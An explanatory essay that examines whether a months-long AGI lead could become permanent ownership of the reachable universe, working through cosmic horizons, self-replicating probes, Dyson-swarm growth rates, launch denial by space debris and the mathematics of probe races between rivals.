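# Could a lead in AGI become a permanent share of the reachable universe?

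## What does the claim say, and how much is at stake?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Some writers on the long-term future argue that the first state, company or coalition to build it could permanently own most of the galaxies that anything from Earth can ever reach. In the strongest version of the claim, a lead of a few months is enough. The leader's AI would quickly do decades' worth of research and engineering, and the leader would launch self-copying spacecraft before anyone else had any to send. These spacecraft would reach the galaxies first and entrench themselves there permanently.

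Nobody has built a self-replicating spacecraft, also known as a von Neumann probe. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson, who has published on the cosmology of expanding civilisations, describes the basic design as an automated craft that can find a world to land on, build infrastructure there and make copies of itself, which leave to do the same elsewhere. He thinks the probes could be small, cheap and unreliable, because one survivor per galaxy is enough to start the copying. He reckons they would fill the Milky Way in less than a million years, though he admits that he passes over quickly some large breakthroughs that would have to come first.

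The AGI lead is how long one party has AGI before its rivals do. The head start is the time between the leader's first launch of probes and the follower's. A party with a ten-month AGI lead could waste it before launching any probes, or could turn it into a head start of many years.

Getting from an AGI lead to a permanent share of the universe takes five steps, and if one of them fails the winner's share shrinks or disappears:

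1. The lead lasts until launch. The leader still has to build an industry that can send probes between galaxies, and the follower must not catch up in the meantime.
2. Early launch means early arrival. A probe that leaves first must not lose to one that leaves later and flies faster.
3. Arrival means possession. A probe that has just reached a galaxy must be able to hold it against one that turns up soon afterwards.
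4. No bargain undoes the result. The follower must have no threat, trade or treaty with which to obtain a share.
5. The holdings endure. Billions of years later the galaxies must still belong to the winner, or to something that pursues the winner's aims.

World domination is a shorter route to the same end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other areas, that is large enough to achieve complete world domination. A leader with that much power does not need to win a race to the galaxies, because it can stop everyone else from launching. The five-step argument is odd because it does not require domination. The follower could remain independent, rich and well armed on Earth and still get nothing beyond it.

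Hardly anybody has defended the whole argument at once, and its parts come from a small literature, little of it peer-reviewed. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 1998 preprint, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that competition would push colonists to use more and more of what they seize for further settlement. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in Six Hours* that six hours of the Sun's output could send probes to every reachable galaxy. The same year, Armstrong and readers of LessWrong, an online forum, debated whether it is better to wait before launching. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) analysed a race between two groups with the same starting point. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) explored how one nation might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, with space resources as one route. Stone's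 forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued that the contests that matter would take place on Earth and around the Sun, where a first mover might build a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a November 2025 essay that war between galaxies favours the defender. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concluded from this in 2026 that whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a land grab lasting a few million years would settle who owns what from then on.

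### The reachable universe

The reachable universe is finite because nothing travels faster than light and the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds small groups of galaxies together, so the Milky Way will keep its 54 companions in the Local Group, but all other galaxies are receding from it. A probe sent to one of them has to cross a gap that widens during the flight, and its progress slows when measured on a map that expands with the universe. If the target is far enough away, the probe never arrives.

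Light that leaves Earth today can reach only the galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe, which is another term for the reachable universe. The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because the light we now receive from the farthest galaxies set out when everything was closer together. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can see are within reach.

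The radius is simple to check from the measured constants. With u standing for the present scale of the universe divided by its scale at some later date, so that u runs from 1 now down to 0 in the infinite future, the distance is

R = (c/H₀) × ∫₀¹ du / √(0.308u³ + 0.692)

Here c/H₀, the speed of light divided by the present expansion rate, is 14.4 billion light years, and matter and dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) make up 0.308 and 0.692 of the universe's energy. The integral is about 1.146, which gives 16.5 billion light years. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from there reaches us with its wavelength stretched by a factor of 2.8, and Ord's figure agrees. Sandberg used a slightly shorter radius of 4.71 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light years, which makes the volume about a fifth smaller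 but doesn't affect the argument.

Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. A recent estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years gave him 17.5 billion, which he rounded up because the count is so uncertain. These galaxies hold somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The figures are upper limits that assume travel at light speed. Reach is proportional to speed, and volume is proportional to the cube of reach, so probes that average half the speed of light could get to an eighth of the total, and probes at a tenth could get to a thousandth. Even at light speed, it would take 30 billion years, about twice the present age of the universe, to arrive at half of the reachable galaxies.

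All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, and physicists do not know whether it does. According to National Geographic, several large observing projects, including the sky survey DESI, exist mainly to find out. If dark energy weakened enough that the expansion stopped accelerating, Ord's horizon would vanish and no galaxy would ever become unreachable. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

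### What a year's delay costs

A civilisation with no rivals loses about one light year from the 16.5-billion-light-year radius of its reachable universe for each year it stays at home. The volume shrinks by three times the proportion that the radius does, so the yearly loss is 3 × 1 / 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

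Delaying by a year would lose three galaxies, which is a huge amount, but Ord thinks the decision should depend on the proportion lost, which is tiny. Even a delay of 50 million years would lose only 1%. A year of extra work would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. Ord says a year's wait would also be justified if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion, but a gain of one part in 16.5 billion is enough to break even, because volume grows with the cube of speed just as it does with the cube of the radius.

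Armstrong had made much the same case on LessWrong in 2013. A probe flies for billions of years, so a small gain in speed adds up over the trip, while a late start sets it back only once, by a fixed amount. Waiting a million years for an extra 0.1% of speed would add 0.3% to the reachable volume and lose 0.02% to the delay. He advised taking as long as the research needed and then going as fast as possible, except for the nearest galaxies, where the trip is too short for extra speed to make up the time.

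Readers objected that he had left out rivals. One argued that a party that waits may find the space around it already occupied by others, who could refuse it passage or stop it from launching at all. Everyone would therefore launch whatever probes they had, even slow ones, and continue the research at the same time. The same reader thought that copying or stealing a faster engine might be much easier than inventing one, which is another reason to leave early and upgrade later. Fear that a single dominant AI was about to appear would make people leave even sooner.

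The other side replied that a faster rival could overtake the leader. Suppose one party launches at 95% of light speed and another launches a million years later at 99%. Leaving cosmic expansion aside, the second party catches up about 23.5 million light years out. At average density, there are roughly fifty galaxies inside that distance. The early party gets those, and the latecomer gets nearly all of the other twenty billion. So the objectors were right that a rival changes the calculation, but the danger they had shown was to nearby galaxies. For the far galaxies, a head start helps only if the follower's probes are no faster, or so little faster that they never catch up.

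### The first-arrival rule

Now suppose that the probes are equally fast. Leader and follower launch from the same place, as two countries on Earth would, and the follower is one year behind. The follower's loss depends on what happens when its probe reaches a galaxy that the leader's probe has already reached. Most of the literature makes a simplifying assumption, the first-arrival rule, under which each star or galaxy belongs to whoever reaches it first. Sandberg adopts it openly, writing that he will "assume claimed resources are inviolable". His reason is that an occupant that can convert matter into energy could burn up everything in a system before it let an invader have it, so the invader would use up resources on the trip and gain none. He grants that this deters only invaders who want the resources.

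Under the rule, a follower one year behind gets nothing, because the leader reaches every galaxy in the sphere first. If a galaxy is 100 million light years away and probes travel at 99% of light speed, the leader's probe arrives after roughly 101 million years and the follower's arrives a year later. Cosmic expansion widens the gap, because it stretches the interval between two departures just as it stretches light. At galaxies that the probes reach 30 billion years from now, the follower would be about six years late.

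| Delay | Lost by a lone civilisation | Lost by a follower at the same speed, under the first-arrival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% | everything |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | everything |
| 100 million years | 2% | everything |
| 1 billion years | 20% | everything |

The middle column is Ord's, and the last column follows from the rule. For a delay of one year, the two columns differ by a factor of about five billion. Most of the dispute over AGI and the cosmos is about which column applies to a party that comes second on Earth.

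Neither column describes a likely world. Ord's calculations assume no rivals, so they don't show that a year's delay hardly matters when there are rivals. The last column gives the leader twenty billion galaxies whether the follower is an hour or a billion years behind, so it almost certainly leaves something out. One omission is speed. No two parties would build probes that perform identically, and over a hundred million light years, a probe that is faster by one part in a hundred million makes up a year. Another is entrenchment time, the time a probe needs after landing to build enough industry to hold a system against the next arrival. If that is longer than the gap between the two probes, arriving first may bring little benefit. A third is that the follower may have something to bargain with before anyone leaves.

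If any of these lets a latecomer take a fixed fraction of each galaxy, such as half, then the middle column applies again, and a follower that is a year late gets its half, less one part in five billion. If none of them does, a follower does as badly after a week's delay as after a century's, so the leader only needs to have some of its AGI lead left on the day its probes depart.

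## How long would an AGI lead have to last before probes could leave?

The leader has to stay ahead from the first AGI until its first fleet of probes launches. In that time, the AI would have to design engines, launchers and self-copying machines. Robots would have to take over mining and manufacturing, since a human workforce takes a generation to grow. The new industry would then have to spread towards the Sun, where more energy is available, build launchers there, and make hundreds of millions of probes.

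### Dismantling Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed timetable for the later steps. Armstrong and Sandberg were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, rather than a race to AGI. They wanted to show that travel between galaxies is easy enough to make the puzzle worse. They asked what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve, assuming that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task a person can do. They expected self-replicating machines and AI some time in the next few millennia, so the paper doesn't estimate how soon after AGI the work could start.

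"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates the mass of the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, by comparing it to an acorn. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns, and the smallest weigh a gram. From that comparison, the paper allows 30 grams for a replicator that includes an AI and manipulator arms. Its cautious upper limit is 500 tons, from a 1980 design that needed 500 years to make a copy of itself.

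A fixed launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe has to carry its own brakes, which make up nearly all its weight. Stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed takes a fusion rocket of about 15 tons. Probes to the farthest galaxies might need almost no braking fuel, because cosmic expansion gradually slows them relative to the galaxies around them. Dust can also destroy a probe. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing a millionth of a milligram hits with about the energy of a grenade, so "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes 40 probes per galaxy at that speed, with one expected to arrive. At the lower speeds it assumes two.

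| Braking rocket | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy (joules) | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
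| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch times assume that a Dyson swarm surrounds the Sun and turns a third of its light into useful power, half of which the launchers waste. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion because the probes fly slower than light and because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

The last two columns show how much depends on the research step. The energy needed rises in proportion to the replicator's mass, so a leader whose first working replicator weighed 30 kilograms would need 250 days of the Sun's output for the fusion fleet, and one that had only the 1980 design would need longer than recorded history. A follower that developed a lighter replicator first could overtake a leader with far more industry.

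The material for the swarm would come from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to half a millimetre of solid iron. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is more than enough, since the mirrors could be a thousandth of a millimetre thick with struts to stiffen them.

Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the available power launches material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes to breaking and refining rock or is lost as waste heat. Half of the mined material is usable for collectors, which take five years to make and put into the right orbit. The collectors beam a third of the sunlight they catch back to Mercury to power more mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85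 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

The last batch of collectors takes five years to be ready, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years. By then the collecting area has grown from 1 km² to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ km², which is 55 doublings, or one every eight months. The area can double in less than the five-year delay because each square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun powers the lifting of enough metal for roughly 135 more square metres every year. Stone's forum post on the stages of space competition, which builds on this scheme, mistakenly uses the five-year delay as the doubling time. At that rate, the swarm would take 275 years to complete.

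Stone also complained that the scheme doesn't account for refining and infrastructure. It does set aside energy for refining, but Stone is right about infrastructure. The diggers, smelters and catapults have to multiply about as fast as the collectors, and the paper only assumes that they do.

A leader in a hurry would launch before the swarm was complete. Ten doublings before completion, at a thousandth of its full size, the swarm could supply the energy for the whole fusion fleet in 250 days. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that aiming the probes at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there would cut the energy needed by another factor of a hundred or a thousand.

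They also mention that dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, which may rule out launching directly from the Sun at these speeds. They suggest launching from a few staging points a few thousand parsecs away instead. One thousand parsecs is about 3,300 light years, so probes might not leave for other galaxies until some ten thousand years after the first launch. They rightly call this delay negligible on a cosmic scale, but in a contest over months it would leave the leader with a long chain of outposts to protect before any probe had left the galaxy.

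### How fast can industry copy itself?

Everything so far depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tried to measure that speed from existing factories. He deliberately assumed no superintelligence or new technology, only AI that can do human cognitive work and run robots.

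One estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Applying his method to the 2017 tables, with robots in place of workers, shows output doubling roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers to staff extra factories, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

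The yearly rate applies once the robots exist, and growth before then is slower. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double after AGI arrived. Electricity would take about four years to double and two more to double again. An AGI lead of a few months would end early in this build-out.

Growth might also speed up over time. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI, and thinks that doubling could take only weeks at the limits of technology.

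Davidson applied the idea to a single AI company that starts with a trillion dollars of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To own more than everyone else, who together hold roughly 400 trillion dollars of capital, the company would have to double its capital every month for nine months, reaching 512 trillion. Davidson said he would bet against monthly doubling straight after AGI. He later thought it more likely, reasoning that the relevant AI is the much stronger kind that would exist after AI systems had finished improving their own software. One commenter added that the first doubling could take 2.4 months if the doubling time then halved with every three doublings.

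With monthly doubling, growing from a square kilometre of panels to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, or four years and seven months. In an intermediate case that is perhaps more believable, the doubling time starts at a year and halves every three doublings until it reaches a month. That takes just under eight years.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of months is useful only if it lasts through years of building. The table assumes a leader six months ahead of a follower on the same path. For each path, it gives the time needed, how much larger the leader's space industry is while both are growing, and how much faster the follower would have to grow to finish at the same time.

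| Doubling time of industry | Time from first panels to full swarm | Leader's size relative to follower | Extra growth speed that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 55 years | 1.4 times | 1% |
| Eight months | 36 years | 1.7 times | 1.4% |
| One year, falling to one month | 7.7 years | 64 times, near the end | 7% |
| One month | 4.6 years | 64 times | 12% |
| One week | 1.1 years | 67 million times | 90% |

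At Binder's speed, a six-month lead gives almost no lasting advantage. The follower can cancel it with machines that copy themselves 1% faster, or by landing 1.4 square kilometres of panels where the leader landed one. Likewise, in Binder's example a two-year head start means four times the production, so a follower could make up for it with an opening investment four times as large. If industry doubled monthly, offsetting a six-month lead would take 64 times the opening investment, and if it doubled weekly, the follower could not catch up by effort alone. The strongest version of the claim, that a lead of months is enough, therefore requires an industry that doubles monthly or faster.

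The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but in AI, followers usually learn from leaders. Davidson points out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, though it revealed little more than a chart of how performance rose with computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques. Robots are harder to hide than software, because anybody who gets hold of one can take it apart.

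The first country to reach AGI would also not necessarily be the first to have a robot industry. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so an American lead in AGI could end up giving China or Germany a head start in space, or giving no country one.

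### Outgrowing everyone else

The table keeps the time gap between the two parties constant. Davidson gives two arguments that this gap might widen by itself, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

The first is about faster-than-exponential growth. Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes, so an American economy eight times Britain's stays eight times Britain's. After AGI, output can buy robots and AI workers, which produce more output, which buys more workers, and the growth rate climbs as the economy gets bigger. Davidson models this with

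Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Growth in this model is proportional to size. Give one bloc 60% of world output and another 40%, and cut off all trade between them. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it produces six times as much as the smaller one. By the time it has grown 200-fold, it makes 99% of everything. The formula runs to infinity in finite time, so it must break down somewhere, and the leader pulls away only if growth continues for long enough before it does.

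The first of four objections Davidson considers is about trade. Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose to a bloc of all other countries. The leader needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar change in relative size would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

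No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips, for example, takes machines and materials from many countries, and cutting off that trade would hurt everyone. Davidson supposes that a sudden break shrinks every economy to a third of its size. The leader would still have over half of what remained, and it would soon recover if output then doubled every year or faster. It could instead decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get trade terms that keep it ahead.

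The objection he finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Catch-up growth made Japan and China rich because copying is easier than inventing. AGI might strengthen this effect, since the leader would have a surplus of thinking and too few things to apply it to. American AI could earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and competing American companies would rush to sell that advice. The next generation of robots would then be built abroad. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales and resist pressure from its own companies, which would slow American growth.

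Davidson's last objection is that a coalition that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for its own members. If 51 of a hundred equal parties join up and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. The 51 might foresee this and refuse to join up. Davidson is not much troubled by this, because a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and allies with a shared ideology may trust each other or use AI to make promises they cannot break.

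He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a small group could plausibly do this after a coup, or an American-led bloc could do it to authoritarian rivals by extending today's export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether anyone would try hard enough. I would add only that the effort would have to hold for years, against both espionage and commercial sales, for a lead of months to last until probes could launch.

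His second argument is that a country could use a temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that reached 90% of world output through better technology would normally lose that share once progress hit its limits and the others caught up. But if it took 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead, it would keep its 90% share permanently, even after the others caught up.

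That argument explains how a leader could keep its share, but not how it could gain a larger one. A country with 60% of world output might take 60% of the solar system and leave the rest to others, who would have good reason to insist on it. The leader gets nearly everything only if the scramble is winner-take-all, and Davidson leaves open whether it is. So the second argument has to be combined with the first, or with some feature of space that lets a small lead grow into a large one.

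### A race around the Sun

Stone's post divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, somebody may take control of the Earth with AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody may take control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm in the second. If that fails too, the competition moves to other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for interstellar launches to decide.

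The second-stage model applies Armstrong and Sandberg's growth curve to two rivals, one starting later than the other. After about 36 years, near the end of construction, the first mover has around five times as much energy as the second. If energy doubles every eight months, a fivefold ratio is a gap of about a year and a half. Stone thinks the first mover could then destroy the second, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but admits that the method is unclear.

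Catching up gets expensive quickly. Four years after the feedback between mining and collecting takes hold, the first mover has about 80 times its initial solar collecting area, and a year later about 150 times. If it began with 500 million dollars, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend 40 billion to catch up. Sharing the Sun may also be unstable, because one party can place its collectors closer in and shade a rival's. Both would then keep moving inwards until their materials could not withstand the heat.

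Stone also considers a secret start. An asteroid-mining company could claim that its panels only powered its mines, and millimetre-thin collectors turned edge-on to the Earth would be almost invisible. Stone gives this about a 20% chance of working, and only for a short time. A commenter thought that estimate too high, because most of the technology does not exist and the people working on parts of it are scattered and short of money. The commenter compared the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. A project larger than Apollo could close the gap faster, but nobody could hide it.

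Leaving the solar system early does not avoid any of these problems. Stone compares a party that sends a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, with one that stays and builds a swarm. The ship would probably take close to a century to arrive. If lasers at home pushed it, the party with the swarm could interfere with the beam and leave the ship too slow, or unable to stop at its destination. Within the same century, the swarm could be launching thousands of better probes.

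The commenters mainly doubted that there would be a gap in starting dates. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would already be racing to expand. One commenter wrote that a one-year gap would be decisive, so no power with the technology would allow one. Waiting a year would be like today's United States choosing not to grow for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country might still get ahead by putting a huge share of its resources into space while its rivals spent theirs on Earth. Another commenter suspected that growth on Earth alone would decide the contest before anybody reached Mercury.

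The no-waiting argument applies to rivals that already have the technology. It does not help a follower that is still six months from AGI and would start at once if it could. It reduces the gap from whatever a careless follower might allow to the AGI lead itself, minus any time the follower saves by copying. With a three-month gap and an eight-month doubling time, the first mover's advantage falls from five times to 1.3 times. With monthly doubling, a three-month gap still gives it an advantage of eight times.

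Stone's model has a larger problem, at least as a route to the galaxies. A follower with a fifth of the leader's energy would have a sixth of the total once the swarm is complete, enough to launch the whole fusion fleet in 36 hours. With 1% of the Sun's output, it could do so in 25 days. Outproducing the follower therefore would not stop it from sending probes to every galaxy the leader sends them to. Those probes would leave later, and how much the delay matters depends on the geometry of the flight. To prevent all competition, the leader would have to use its extra power to stop the launches.

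### Stopping the other side's launches

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, examines one way a leader could stop rivals from launching probes, which is to fill the space around Earth with debris so that no rocket gets through. The leader would first send out craft able to rebuild a whole industry by themselves, and then create the debris.

The expected number of fatal collisions for a rocket is nσvT, where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the fragments' speed relative to the rocket and T is the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−nσvT). At present a rocket crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, and Moorhouse expects one fatal collision in two million launches. On pessimistic assumptions, a runaway cascade of accidental collisions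 raises the expected number to only 0.25 per launch, so about four launches in five still get through.

Deliberate debris could be much worse, because an attacker can choose the size of the pieces. Millimetre-sized grains, such as sand or ball bearings, are too small to track but large enough to disable a rocket. The rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially with the expected number of collisions. At ten expected collisions, it would take about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. At a hundred, no feasible number of attempts would be enough.

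Shielding could let many rockets through. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast fragment into a spray, and a wall behind it absorbs the spray over a wide area. Moorhouse calculates that, behind such a sheet, a wall 0.66 centimetres thick would stop a centimetre-wide piece of aluminium. The tanks of existing rockets are already about half a centimetre thick. Shields that stopped 99% of fragments would cut the expected number of penetrating hits from a hundred to one, and more than a third of launches would get through. If the attacker found a material that the outer sheet could not shatter, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick, which would be heavy, though very large rockets might still be able to carry it. Moorhouse thinks the escaping rocket is more likely than not to get through in the end.

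The debris also falls back to Earth, the smallest pieces soonest, so the attacker has to keep replacing it. Launching it from the Moon would take less energy, but loose rock thrown towards Earth does not settle into a low orbit unless it is steered, and a slow approach would give everyone else months to respond. Moorhouse said in replies on LessWrong that deliberate debris seemed like it could matter enormously before he studied it, and much less afterwards.

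Debris is only one way to block launches, and possibly a poor one. Moorhouse did not analyse sabotaging launch sites, intercepting rockets as they climb, or firing weapons down from orbit, and he says these could be far more effective. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, the shorter version of his work, notes that armed forces have probably already studied interception during the climb, as a defence against nuclear missiles. A leader with several times its rival's industry and better AI might well be able to shoot down everything the rival launched. It would have to do this for as long as it wanted to keep the rival out of space, and the rival would very likely treat the attacks as an act of war.

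Rivals could use the same weapons against the leader. A power that starts loading rockets with sand, or shooting down other people's, invites strikes on its own launch sites, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. Rivals could also send their own craft before the way closed. Moorhouse points out that these craft would only need to obstruct the leader's for long enough, not found a civilisation. A leader that could defeat everybody who objected would already dominate the Earth and would not need the debris. Launch denial therefore seems to require the decisive strategic advantage that the five-step argument was supposed to do without.

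The leader's industry in space would be most exposed when it was new. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, says that planners tend to regard attack in space as easier than defence. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, no new collector comes into service for the first five years. Until then the project depends on a single square kilometre of panels on the surface of Mercury, and a rival that was years behind in AI could wreck it with one well-aimed missile.

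## Who gets what when rivals launch from the same place?

Light crosses the Earth in 0.04 seconds, so a country gains at most that much over a rival by being on the side of the planet nearer to a given galaxy. If two rivals built their launchers on opposite sides of Mercury's orbit, the difference would still be only six and a half minutes. These differences are too small to matter, so the order in which rivals' probes arrive depends on when the probes leave and how fast they fly.

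### Equal speeds

If both sides' probes are equally fast, the leader's get everywhere first. At nearby stars they are early by exactly the head start, T, and at distant galaxies they are early by more. On a map that expands with the universe, a probe close to light speed covers a distance of c·dt/a in a short time dt, where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Leader and follower have the same map distance to cover. The follower misses the opening stretch, when a year's flight covers a lot of map, and makes it up at the end, when a year's flight covers less. So

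margin at arrival = T × (size of the universe at arrival / size at launch)

The table applies this to a one-year head start. Its numbers, and the other worked figures below without a named source, are new calculations, not published results.

| Flight time | Target's present distance | Leader's margin at arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 0.97 billion light years | 1.07 years |
| 10 billion years | 7.4 billion light years | 1.9 years |
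| 30 billion years | 13.6 billion light years | 6 years |
| 50 billion years | 15.6 billion light years | 19 years |

Slower probes lose speed as they coast, which complicates the calculation, but a follower with the same launch speed still never catches up. Under the first-arrival rule, the leader gets every target it has probes for.

What a one-year lead wins then depends largely on whether probes claim whole galaxies or single stars. If a whole galaxy goes to the first probe that lands anywhere in it, a year is enough to take everything. If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, a one-year lead protects only the star where the leader's probe lands, because the neighbouring stars are usually several light years away and the leader's next generation of probes can't reach them within the year. A follower that lands elsewhere in the same galaxy gets the star it reaches and can start spreading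 from there.

The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme version of this. One party sends a single inert probe to each galaxy at 99% of light speed. Ten thousand years later, a rival launches a probe at the same speed, but this one gathers material and copies itself in flight, so it arrives as a swarm wide enough to settle the whole galaxy at once. The post estimates that the first probe's descendants will have spread over a radius of at most twenty thousand light years before the swarm arrives. That is at most 16% of the area of a disc the size of the Milky Way, and the latecomer gets the rest.

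The swarm may be impossible, but a follower could get much of the same effect by aiming ordinary probes at many different stars in each galaxy. The leader could defend against this by aiming at every star itself. Sandberg counts about 10²² stars in the reachable universe, and sending one kilogram to each at 96% of light speed would use the Sun's entire output for 200,000 years. Six hours of that output is enough to send a probe or two to each galaxy, but this would secure the whole reachable universe only if rivals treat a galaxy as indivisible.

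### A faster follower

Suppose now that the follower's probes are faster. The leader's probe, at speed v₁, reaches a target at distance r after a time r/v₁. The follower's, at speed v₂, gets there at T + r/v₂. The two are equal at

r* = T × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

The leader reaches everything nearer than r* first, and the follower reaches everything beyond it first. The formula ignores cosmic expansion, which makes little difference within a billion light years. Farther out, expansion helps the faster side, because coasting probes slow down and a small difference in speed grows.

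For very fast probes, gamma factors are easier to compare than speeds. The gamma factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), is the ratio of a probe's total energy to its rest energy. Sandberg calculates that a species that turned 27% of its resources into probes, and the rest into energy to launch them, would reach γ = 3.7, or 96.28% of light speed. A follower that reached γ = 3.8 would travel at 96.48% of light speed and need 3.7% more launch energy per kilogram. If the leader had a one-year head start, the follower would catch up at a distance r* of about 470 light years.

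At the local density of stars, about 1.8 million stars lie within that distance, less than a thousandth of one percent of the Milky Way. The leader gets those stars, while the follower gets the rest of the galaxy and all the other galaxies by using a few percent more energy.

Over longer distances, the follower needs an even smaller speed advantage. Sandberg estimates that on a trip of a billion light years, going faster by one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. The next table shows how much higher the follower's gamma factor must be to cancel a one-year head start, for leaders at three speeds. At these speeds, the follower needs roughly that much more energy per kilogram.

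| Distance to target | Leader at γ = 3.7 | Leader at γ = 100 | Leader at γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 15% | impossible | impossible |
| 50,000 light years (across much of the Milky Way) | 0.024% | 29% | impossible |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 0.0005% | 0.4% | impossible |
| 1 billion light years | 0.0000012% | 0.001% | 12% |

A rival that launches a year after the leader cannot catch up if even a flash of light sent at the same time as the rival would arrive behind the leader's probe. For a probe at γ = 3.7, this is true only for the first 26 light years. For it to be true for a billion light years, the probe would need a γ of about 22,000.

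### Waiting for a better engine

A rival that launches later may travel faster because it has newer equipment. Engineers worried about this long before anyone applied it to AGI. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the "incessant obsolescence postulate", which holds that whenever you launch an interstellar probe, a later one with newer equipment will arrive first. Andrew Kennedy called the same idea the incentive trap, and the novelist David Brin called it Zeno's paradox in reverse. The postulate cannot hold forever because speed has an upper limit. Eventually, waiting another year would shorten the trip by less than a year, so it is better to launch then than to keep waiting.

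Kennedy turned this into a formula. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) corrects it for relativity, assuming that speeds keep growing by 4.72% a year, as human speeds have over roughly the last two centuries. For a star ten light years away, the correction changes the best time to leave from when probes can reach 46% of light speed to when they can reach 40%, because extra energy adds less speed as a probe gets faster.

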